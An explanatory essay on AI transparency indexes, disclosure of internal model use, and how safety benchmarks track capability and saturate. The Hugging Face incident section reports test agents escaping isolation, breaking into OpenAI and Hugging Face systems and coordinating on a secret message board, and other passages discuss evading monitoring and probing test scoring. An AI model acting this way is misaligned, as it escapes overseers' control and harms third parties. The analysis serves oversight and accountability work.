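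The concession has had limited success so far. Only IBM disclosed the sources of its licensed data, even though the press has reported widely on licensing deals between AI companies and publishers. The top five sources may also make up very little of the data, such as 5% if a company licenses equal amounts of text from 100 publishers. Another new indicator still requires a full description of the data, detailed enough for outsiders to replicate it, but is worth only one point.

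Wan and colleagues also aligned the data indicators with a European Union template for the training data summaries that EU law requires developers to publish. They expect the requirement to raise scores from the 2026 edition onward, which would be a real gain in transparency even if it saturated those indicators.

The rule on missing information is harder to justify. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company may not know how much energy its training run consumed. It can now earn the point by saying so and naming the company it depends on for the figure. If a contract forbids disclosure, the developer can generally earn the point by being clear about the contract.

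A company that explains why it can't publish its energy use receives the same point as one that publishes it. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the explanation is true and shows regulators whom to ask for the figure. But the public still doesn't learn the figure, and the rule gives developers less reason to press their suppliers for it.

According to Wan and colleagues, no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Yet Writer, which sells its models to other businesses, earned all five points for usage data, presumably in part because it explained that it lacks this information from the businesses that deploy its models. One of the five indicators covers the geographic distribution of use, which no developer disclosed in 2024. Writer now has a point for that indicator, but readers may know little more than before about where people use these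 models.

To be excused for a gap under the rule, a company apparently has to admit that it doesn't have the figure. AI21 Labs referred to its computing providers' sustainability programmes, but Wan and colleagues still counted it among the ten companies that disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact.

### New subjects

Synthetic data shows most clearly why the indicators needed updating. Under the old indicator on data augmentation, a developer could earn the point by describing any steps it took to add to its data, or by reporting that it took none. That reveals little about a model trained largely on synthetic data, so the new indicators cover the sources and purpose of that data.

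Other new indicators have no real predecessor. One covers the agent protocols a model supports, which are shared formats for connecting it to tools or other agents. Nine companies earned this point, some merely by naming the protocols, while Alibaba earned the same point for an openly licensed repository with worked examples. A new indicator can evidently reintroduce a low bar, and this one may need to be made stricter before long.

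To focus more on companies, the team added indicators on the organization chart for staff who develop and deploy the model, the company's plans for future models, and its oversight arrangements. Some of these are much harder to satisfy than others. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed an organization chart, whereas nine companies published a roadmap of forthcoming models or features. Wan and colleagues observe that some companies use roadmaps to attract investment, so many would probably publish one without the index.

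### What left the list

Because the total stays at 100, adding 55 indicators meant dropping many old ones, some of them important. No definition on the 2025 list covers the copyright or licence status of the training data, the personal information in it, or who created it. The new indicators on web crawling and payment for licensed data relate to copyright, but they don't require a company to reveal how much of its data is under copyright.

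In 2024 the only developer to meet any of these four indicators was BigCode, a research collaboration supported by Hugging Face and ServiceNow. The 2025 edition did not include BigCode, so if the index had kept the indicators, every company might again have scored zero on them. Dropping them makes the index better at distinguishing between companies, but developers also no longer lose points for disclosing nothing about a subject that is still before the courts.

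Three of the four indicators that no developer met in 2024 covered the market sectors a model affects, the individuals it affects, and reports on its usage. The team replaced them with indicators covering matters such as how many people use a company's products each month, which large businesses use the model, and the company's largest government contracts. Companies can report this information more easily because it concerns their own customers, but it is only indirect evidence of how a model affects an industry or the people in it.

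The 2025 index also covers less about how users can challenge a developer's decisions. The old list covered whether a developer justified its enforcement actions, whether users could appeal them, and whether people could seek redress for harm. Wan and colleagues replaced the first two with indicators on how often the developer enforces its usage policy and how the policy varies by region. No 2025 definition mentions redress. Enforcement statistics are useful, but someone who has lost access to a service probably cares more about whether they can appeal.

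### Whether the new list works better

Scores varied more under the new indicators. The standard deviation rose from 3.6 to 8.8 points in the downstream domain and from 3.6 to 6.2 in the model domain. For half of the 30 model indicators, between four and eight of the 13 companies earned the point, so each of these indicators distinguished between the companies in at least 36 of the 78 possible pairs, close to the maximum of 42. Only four of the 100 indicators, including the one on terms of use, were met by all 13 companies. IBM met 95, so at most five could have been met by no company.

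The revision may not account for all of the extra spread, because the companies changed too. Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score. Even so, a list with so few indicators met by every company or by none works well for comparing companies within one edition.

The evidence that the new indicators are less ambiguous is weaker. The two scorers agreed on 85.3% of decisions in 2024 and about four percentage points more in 2025. But companies disclosed less in 2025, which may explain some of the increase, because scorers seldom disagree about a blank answer. The team also gave companies an example of an adequate disclosure for each indicator for the first time, which probably made answers easier to write and to score. Wan and colleagues credit these examples with making disclosures more standardized, and note that IBM followed their format in almost every answer. Standardized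 disclosures make companies easier to compare, but they may also favour companies willing to write to a template.

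## What counts as transparency when models reason, act and are used before release

A company is transparent about a subject if particular readers can learn enough about it for a particular purpose. Anyone writing an indicator therefore has to decide what the disclosure should cover, who should be able to read it, and what those readers should be able to do with it.

People need different information about training data. An author who suspects that a company used her books needs the names of its sources. A privacy regulator needs to know whether the data contain personal messages, and a linguist may need only the share of text in each language. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) makes a similar point about copyright holders, privacy watchdogs and researchers. If a company published only a table of languages,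 the linguist would have enough information but the author would not.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on publicly available information. A company that sent regulators a thorough confidential report but published nothing would earn no points. That is reasonable for a public index, but it is a limitation when the most useful information is too sensitive to publish.

Transparency also differs from openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if anyone can obtain its weights, the numbers it learns in training. With the weights, a researcher can test a model freely but still can't tell where its training data came from. Bommasani and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their weights, scored only 32 and 26 for transparency in 2025, while Writer, which keeps its weights private, scored 72.

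### Disclosed, usable and checkable

The 2025 index asked companies how they acquire training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI answered that its data included information from the public internet, information it accesses through partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The scorers gave OpenAI no point because this answer left the exact methods unclear. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned the point after listing public web data up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it generated itself.

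A disclosure is usable if its intended reader can act on it without asking the company for more. Neither Anthropic's answer nor OpenAI's gives any amounts, but a Claude user could learn from Anthropic's that the company trained on the data of people who had opted in. OpenAI's answer leaves it unclear to ChatGPT users whether anyone had been asked.

OpenAI also wrote that its data pipeline includes "rigorous filtering", but it received no credit for this. The index team's example answer for that indicator lists six steps in order, such as removing duplicates and keeping only English text. OpenAI did earn the point on web crawling, because it named its crawler, GPTBot, and explained how website owners can block it.

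A disclosure is checkable if someone other than the company can find out whether it is true. The crawler statement is partly checkable, because a website owner who has blocked GPTBot can check the server's records for further visits, though these would not reveal a crawler that used another name. The size of a training dataset is much harder to check. A figure of three trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads) can be used to compare models, but the public has to trust the company that it is correct.

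A change in what a company discloses can serve one purpose better and another worse. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had trained on 16,000 chips of a certain type. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, 7.38 million, but no longer the number of chips, which Wan and colleagues count as a partial regression. But the 2025 disclosure is better for estimating electricity use, which can't be calculated from the number of chips alone. Each chip draws at most 700 watts, so the chips used up to about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment.

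Public information is also of little use if nobody can find it. For the six companies that submitted no report of their own, Wan and colleagues searched for disclosures by hand and separately had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. The agent found additional relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company, even though the researchers had spent weeks searching. It also missed information the researchers had found, on an average of eight indicators, and returned irrelevant material that only an expert could weed out. An ordinary reader would presumably do worse than both the researchers and the agent.

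### How the object of disclosure has moved

OpenAI's answers on data acquisition show the effect of the shift from web text to newer sources. It earned a point on only one of the 12 indicators, web crawling. It did not disclose which of its products supplied training data or which models it used to generate synthetic data.

A figure for the computing power used in the final training run once covered most of the computation behind a model's abilities. Reasoning models also improve by computing more while they answer, so the same model can be much more capable when its operator lets it run for longer. The 2025 list has an indicator for the computation and time a model needs on one clearly specified task, and only IBM and Writer met it. A single task is also a weak basis for comparison, since the developer can usually choose how much computation the model uses on it. A small table of scores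 at several levels of computation would be more informative.

An agent's capabilities depend on its tools and permissions as well as its model. One company might let an agent read a calendar, while another lets an agent built on the same model run commands on company servers. The 2025 definitions cover supported agent protocols and the model's standing instructions, but not which systems an agent may reach or how long it may work before a person looks at the results.

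### A model used inside the company for months

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites this example and reports what participants expected companies to do with models that can carry out AI research themselves. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, but companies would have a commercial reason to keep these models internal, since a company that keeps its best research tool to itself may widen its lead.

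Employees may give such a model more access than any customer has. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on "privileged tasks", which include writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. A model that is faulty or misaligned (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) could damage its successors through such work. The paper's definition includes publicly available models if the developer also uses them for privileged tasks. Earlier work counted only models that nobody outside the company could use, which would leave out a public model that writes its successor's training code.

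Several 2025 indicators come close to covering the use of models before release. One requires developers to disclose the stages of a model's release, and seven companies met it. Google answered that deployment "may start with testing internally", without giving dates or describing what the model did during that time. Another indicator covers how a company divides its computing power among teams, but the company need not disclose how much of it runs internal models. The indicator on risk evaluation requires publication only at release, so a company could use a model internally for six months, publish its evaluation on launch day and earn the point.

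The index probably won't cover a model that the company never releases. Each edition scores one flagship model per company, and Wan and colleagues excluded developers that had not released a model in 2025. An indicator on internal use would therefore need to apply to the whole company.

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer this to a section in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, because system cards follow the release schedule and may omit internal work unrelated to the released model. A better indicator could be worded as follows:

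> In the past 90 days, has the developer published which privileged tasks its models performed, how long they typically worked without human direction, and what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviewed?

Companies can evidently disclose some details of how they use models before release. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statements that it used its Mythos model widely inside the company late in development, that it allowed 24 hours for alignment stress tests before that use began, and that staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity. The 24-hour figure is especially useful because readers can judge whether a day is long enough.

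The proposed indicator has weaknesses too. A company that reviews 2% of changes would earn the same point as one that reviews 98%. That is right for an index of transparency, but readers could easily misread the score. The percentages would also be comparable only if companies counted changes the same way. One company might count a thousand automatic edits as a single change, while another might count each edit separately.

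Some answers, such as how a company monitors its models, are too sensitive to publish in full because a misaligned model or an attacker could use them to avoid detection. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies write a system card before internal deployment and give it, at a minimum, to the staff who use the model and to selected government bodies. Those readers would get the information while they could still act on it, but a public index would have nothing to score unless the company also published a summary.

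Outsiders would still need a way to check the report. According to Charnock and colleagues, a member of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR later assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A company can also publish an outside opinion on evidence that it won't release. Anthropic (2025) did this in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which redacts some passages but includes METR's review. Anthropic finalized that report on October 26 using evidence that ended on August 20, so it was already two months out of date.

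### A summary in place of the reasoning

Some companies show users only a summary of what a reasoning model writes before it answers, perhaps partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. In the full text, the model writes that it found no reliable source on one of them and is relying on information about a similar drug. The user reads only that the model considered known interactions, which may be true but omits what she most needed to know.

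The relevant 2025 indicator is whether end users can see the intermediate tokens, the text a model produces on the way to its answer. The one-line definition doesn't specify whether a summary counts. Counting summaries would give a company that shows only an edited version the same point as one that shows everything, while excluding them would give a company with informative summaries the same score as one that shows nothing.

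A summary of a model's reasoning may be good for customers but nearly useless for oversight. A user who wants to follow an argument may prefer a short summary to thousands of words of false starts, but a safety researcher looking for signs of deception needs the original, since a summary could leave out the sentence that matters. The October 2026 study of transcripts from saturated tests was also much less accurate in coding and science when the researchers removed the reasoning.

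Even when published in full, a model's written reasoning may not match what influenced its answer. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish the results of faithfulness tests, which measure how closely the two match. A summary may also misrepresent the written reasoning, and only the company can measure this while the original text stays private.

Splitting the indicator into three points would make sense. The first could depend on whether the company tells users that they are reading a summary and explains how the summary is produced. The second could require a measured omission rate. For example, reviewers could compare a random sample of summaries with the originals and count how often a summary leaves out something that would change a reader's view of the answer. The third could depend on whether named outside researchers can study the full text under agreed conditions.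 A company that wants to protect its methods from competitors could still earn all three.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, several models escaped the isolation meant to keep them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models ran with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model drove most of the incident. Underhill's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI never intended to release that model.

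The public learned about it in stages:

| Date | Who disclosed | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Someone had broken into its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its models had caused the incident during an evaluation |
| By July 29 | Hugging Face | A technical account of what the agents did |
| August 5 | OpenAI | A timeline, and the agents' use of a secret message board |
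| August 26 | OpenAI | A 37-page technical report |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page outside analysis |

OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it found that its agents were probably responsible. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates that finding to July 20 (OpenAI, 2026), and OpenAI published its first statement the next day (OpenAI, 2026). It took longer to notice the agents' role. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its own agents were behind the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved, which Hugging Face had already done.

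The underlying behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the incident, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

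One 2025 indicator directly relevant to this case covers whether the developer discloses major security incidents involving "the model", which in the index means the flagship. This incident might therefore count only if the flagship was among the models under test. The indicator's definition doesn't cover when the company detected an incident or how long it took to report it. The indicator on misuse doesn't fit this case because no user misused anything.

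OpenAI's earlier scores would have given little warning of the July incident. In 2025, OpenAI earned every available point for its o3 model's downstream mitigations, the protections that surround a released model. The technical report says that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Those protections apparently did not cover the research environment, where the danger arose. A reader could have known all about ChatGPT's safeguards without knowing anything about the conditions in which OpenAI tested its next models.

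An indicator written with this case in mind could be:

> Does the developer report serious incidents involving any model it has trained, released or not, within 15 days of detecting them, and give the dates when the behaviour began and when the developer detected and disclosed it?

California's law normally gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. Without the three dates, a rule about prompt disclosure could reward a company for looking less carefully, because the time limit starts only when the company notices something.

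The indicator should also separate the company's own account from an outside one. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their review could help explain the attack, but most of the missed warnings fell outside those dates, so the public account of that failure comes largely from OpenAI.

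The outside review was useful within its limits. In late July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers to pass the test, but METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully might not stop an agent that is investigating the scoring.

OpenAI also revised its account as it learned more. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services and said that some other incidents were unrelated. Dubach argues that dated corrections preserve a record of what a company knew at each point, which silent changes would destroy, so they shouldn't be seen as a sign of failure. An indicator could easily require dated corrections, and anyone with saved copies of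 the page could check whether a company complied.

### Whether disclosure leads to accountability

More disclosure doesn't necessarily make a company more accountable. A company can publish a great deal without changing its behavior unless someone can understand the information, verify it and impose consequences if it reveals a problem.

Some of the growth in disclosure is extra text that adds little information. Wan and colleagues found that answers had become longer, partly because companies now explain that they won't answer. Anthropic used the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators, Amazon acknowledged that it disclosed nothing publicly for 33, and Google did so for 30. These account for 90 of the three companies' 300 answers. Lists of mitigations can also mislead. Eight of the 13 companies listed the mitigations they apply after training, but only Anthropic,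 IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of whether these work.

A company may also avoid examining its own practices closely if it would have to publish what it finds, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. It may point to a competitor with weaker rules to argue that its own are good enough, and a public ranking provides many such comparisons. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies would be more willing to cooperate with confidential reviews. That is probably true, but the public would then have to rely on the reviewer.

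These objections are strongest against vague or voluntary statements. A standard document with a due date is harder to evade, because outsiders can see when it is missing and draw conclusions from its absence. Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late, and Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

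Standard questions can also lead companies to disclose information that they don't publish under general commitments. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had made commitments to the US government, including one to protect their model weights from theft. At the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures, some for the first time in response to the index's questions. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure a trend. Anthropic and Google both earned the point for disclosing these measures, although they had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. This suggests that companies can describe their protections in enough detail to satisfy outsiders without helping thieves.

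The quality of a document matters as much as its existence. Wan and colleagues observe that model cards and technical reports often omit basic facts such as the model's size and architecture. Anthropic (2025) condenses its long technical assessments into short summaries on its *Transparency Hub*, which suits readers who wouldn't read a system card. But plain language doesn't make an inaccurate document accurate, as Dubach says of incident reports.

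Blankvoort and colleagues used quality standards from software development to devise a way to grade the training-data summaries that European law now requires. Of the five summaries they graded, only Microsoft's for Phi failed. The summary for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI initiative, received top marks throughout, and Hugging Face's summary for its SmolLM model also passed. As of March 2026, they had found no summary in the required form from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

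Five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, are weak evidence of how the largest companies would perform. But small teams produced good ones, which weakens the argument that such summaries are too burdensome. A high grade for detail doesn't show that the details are true. Outsiders would need access to the training data to verify them, and in the 2025 index only IBM had granted it.

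## How the meaning of safety changes with capability

Researchers have used "safe" to describe a model's answers, its abilities, and the protections around it. As models become more capable, one of these can become safer while another becomes less safe, so a rising safety score means little unless readers know which one it measures.

In the first sense, a model is safe if it gives harmless answers, for example by refusing to explain how to make a bomb. In the second, it is safe if it lacks dangerous capabilities, so that it couldn't help much with a bomb even if it answered. In the third, it may well be able to help, but it is safe if its developer has adequate safeguards for a model of that ability. These include refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who may use the model, and security against theft of its weights.

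Suppose that people send each of two models 1,000 requests for help with a serious crime. The older model complies with 100, but it is so limited that only one of its answers is useful. The newer model complies with only 10, but five of its answers are useful. On a test of harmless answers, the newer model scores 99% and the older one 90%, even though the newer one gave five times as many useful answers. If someone removed the refusals from both models and the same share of each model's answers were useful, the older model would give 10 useful answers and the newer one 500.

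The last comparison matters most for models with public weights, because anyone with the weights and some skill can retrain a model to stop refusing, and the developer's filters don't apply to a copy on someone else's computer. For such a model, safety in the second sense is nearly the only obstacle to a determined criminal.

A weak model can also score well on harmlessness because it doesn't understand the question. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops industry tests for AI. In a pilot study of models that answer questions about images, they found that some open models were "safe by accident" because the models misunderstood requests they should have recognized and rejected. A more capable successor would understand the same requests and might answer them.

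Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The suite has five tests of whether models answer harmlessly, on topics such as social bias and self-harm. Stanford HAI suggests that it may no longer be fine-grained enough to show meaningful differences between models. Readers can also learn very little from these high scores about what the same models could do for someone who got past their refusals.

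### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. The title refers to general improvements in AI that pass for progress on safety. The models tested are long out of date, but the method remains useful.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

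Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a correlation in that region tells a reader little that a capability benchmark would not. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. The results ranged very widely:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages of text | 0.89 |
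| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user favours | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

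Researchers had used QuALITY, which may look out of place, in experiments on how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Overall, Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability and to the amount of computation used in training.

The table also shows that the meanings of safety conflict in real data. In the same set of models, the more capable ones avoided more misconceptions and recognized more moral considerations, but they also showed more knowledge of biological weapons and flattered users more. A developer could have trained a larger model, done no safety work, and truthfully reported better results on TruthfulQA and ETHICS.

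The choice of formula can by itself turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while another always gives 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. The second scores much better only because it is right more often. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.201 for a measure of calibration error alone.

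These correlations don't make the safety properties any less real. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug is better off with a model that avoids misconceptions, whether the improvement came from safety work or from greater capability. Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned with where researchers should direct their effort, and argued that problems larger models will solve anyway need less of it. That reason for discounting gains from capability also applies to an index that grades developers on their safety work, but not to a guide for customers.

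A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero. The sample is also only 26 models, so a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.7, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because models from the same family tend to resemble each other. The results can therefore distinguish QuALITY from Discrim-Eval, but not a benchmark just above the line from one just below it.

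The treatment of negative correlations is more questionable. Ren and colleagues judged WMDP "not prone to safetywashing" because a developer can't improve its score by making the model more capable. That is true, but at a correlation of −0.88, the score tracks capability as closely as it would at 0.88. However carefully its developer protects it, a knowledgeable model looks dangerous on WMDP, while an ignorant one looks safe.

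Ren and colleagues agree that comparing safety methods on the same model would avoid the problem if everyone did it, but they doubt that such norms last. Their example is a part of the bias benchmark BBQ in which the text states the answer outright. BBQ's makers included these questions as a reading exercise for comparison with the ambiguous ones, and scores on them had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those scores as a safety measure.

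The later comparison of 56 benchmarks showed that tests of refusal, bias and unsafe content often disagree with other tests that have the same label. Ren and colleagues had found that scores in similar areas depended least on capability. Safety benchmarks can therefore be largely independent of capability and still not measure a single property. Ulurmak and Kurban still consider the relationship between capability scores and the robustness of safety behaviour poorly understood. They recommend reporting capability, robustness of behaviour and governance disclosure separately, as they do in an exploratory audit of ten models. This seems sensible, because readers can't tell from a single safety score which of the three has changed.

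### When models pass the test for a dangerous capability

A test meant to rule out a dangerous capability is usually much easier than causing the harm. A model that can't answer multiple-choice questions about virology could hardly guide someone through making a virus, so a low score is good evidence that this danger is small, provided the testers tried seriously to elicit the model's best performance.

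A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because making a virus also takes equipment, manual skill and the ability to work out why an experiment failed, and the questions cover none of these. Once models pass, the test can no longer show that they are safe. This kind of test then loses its entire purpose, even if the models' scores still differ, whereas an ordinary benchmark stays useful until it saturates and can no longer rank the best models.

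The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a more realistic cyberattack test. Its cyber range is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 successive steps to take over fully. In its April 2026 evaluation, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

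Before that result, no tested model had finished the range, but this offered limited reassurance. If a model fails all ten attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 26%, and an attacker can usually try again. The result still left open whether Mythos Preview could take over a well-defended network, because the institute's range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

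Developers have run into the same difficulty with their own tests. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of its automated evaluations for AI research, so they no longer helped to rule out the next capability threshold. It based its decision about that threshold mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

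Expert judgement of this kind can cover things that are hard to test, such as whether a model notices that a project is going wrong. But the group had only 16 people, and they all worked for the company whose product they were judging. An outside panel would have less of a conflict of interest but also less daily experience with the model. A company that relies on such a survey could at least publish the exact question and the spread of answers.

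Harder tasks are the most obvious replacement. The institute could add defenders to its network, and test designers can replace questions about biology with problems from real laboratory work. Harder tasks restore the value of a low score only until models pass them. Each round also tends to cost more, because tasks that take an expert several days are expensive to design and mark.

Human trials come closer to measuring actual harm. In mid-2025, the research organization Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks like those needed to produce a virus, some with language models and others with only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. These percentages correspond to about four people and five people, too few to show whether the models helped. The results are compatible with anything from language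 models reducing the success rate by three quarters to nearly tripling it. Active Site published the results in February 2026, when more capable models were already available, so even a precise result would have applied to an earlier generation.

The other replacement is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. While models were weak, it was enough to argue that the model couldn't do the dangerous thing. When a developer can no longer argue this, it has to show that its filters catch most attempts, that attackers can't easily get around them and that the weights are secure. This moves the claim from the second meaning of safety to the third. Unlike a test score, a safety case has no natural scale. Two companies may defend different claims with different evidence, so an index would have to rely on someone's judgement to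 compare them.

### Grading against a moving reference

Another way to handle saturation in tests of whether answers are harmless is to grade models relative to each other, as AILuminate does. In the official test, MLCommons sends a system 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. A group of specially trained language models marks whether each reply violates the benchmark's guidelines, and people check a small share of the marks.

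The system's score is the percentage of its replies that violate the guidelines. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system, and the ratio determines every grade except the highest, which has a fixed limit. The last two columns of the table show how the grade boundaries would move if the reference system's violation rate fell from a hypothetical 2% to 1%.

| Grade | Rule | Reference at 2% | Reference at 1% |
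|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies violate the guidelines | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to below 3 times | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more | 3% or more |

A chatbot that violates the guidelines in 2% of its replies would fall from Good to Fair without any change in its behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, and they expect the reference to improve over time and raise expectations for everyone.

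The reference comes from "accessible" systems, which have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their scores, both overall and for each hazard. This guarantees that at least two small, open systems earn Good or better, and it prevents the largest companies from setting a standard that only they can meet.

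Using the worse of the two as the reference makes a considerable difference to the grades. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Google's small open model Gemma 2 9b as Very Good, so its violation rate was at most half that of the reference. If Gemma had been the reference, every other system's ratio to the reference would have at least doubled. A system that matches the present reference is graded Good, but it would have been graded Fair at best.

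Of the 15 systems on that page, four are graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, so the grades distinguish 70 of the 105 possible pairs. The list consists of models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't show how today's products would score. MLCommons deliberately included OLMo, the system graded Poor, as an older model with less safety training, to show that the test was not too easy.

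None of the 15 systems was graded Excellent, and evaluator errors may be part of the reason. MLCommons tuned its evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it often marks harmless replies as violations. The limit for Excellent is 12 violations in 12,000 replies. If the evaluator wrongly flagged two in every thousand harmless replies and nobody corrected the errors, a flawless system would be recorded as having about 24 violations and fall short of Excellent.

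Ghosh and colleagues argue that the bias affects the relative grades much less, since the reference system's score has the same bias. But the bias doesn't cancel completely. Suppose a system's true violation rate is 1% and the reference's is 2%, giving a ratio of 0.5 and a grade of Very Good. If the evaluator also flags 1% of harmless replies, the measured rates are about 2% and 3%, so the ratio rises to 0.67 and the grade drops to Good. False alarms like these move every system's ratio closer to 1, which makes systems look more alike than they are.

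Relative grading won't postpone saturation forever either. If the reference's violation rate fell to 0.2%, the limit for Very Good would be 0.1%, the same as for Excellent. The scale would then have four distinct grades instead of five, and MLCommons would have to write harder prompts or change the grading scale.

### What an old grade is worth

MLCommons requires anyone who publishes an AILuminate result to give the version number and, once that version has been retired, to declare that its results are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between results from the same version and language. This rule doesn't allow a reader to conclude that a chatbot has become less safe because it was graded Good in one version and Fair in the next.

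This is an honest way to handle a break in series, since it prevents companies from advertising an old grade after the standard has risen. The drawback is that the grades can't show whether chatbots in general are becoming safer. Even the underlying violation rates are not strictly comparable over time, because MLCommons expects to add or replace prompts as threats change.

A relative grade also can't show whether a system is safe enough. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good in one answer as a "competitive" level of safety given the state of the art, and in another as the "minimum acceptable" level. The first description follows from the grading method, which compares systems with two small open models. The second is a judgement about how much risk people should accept. The comparison can't settle that, because a system could be competitive even when every system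 is dangerous.

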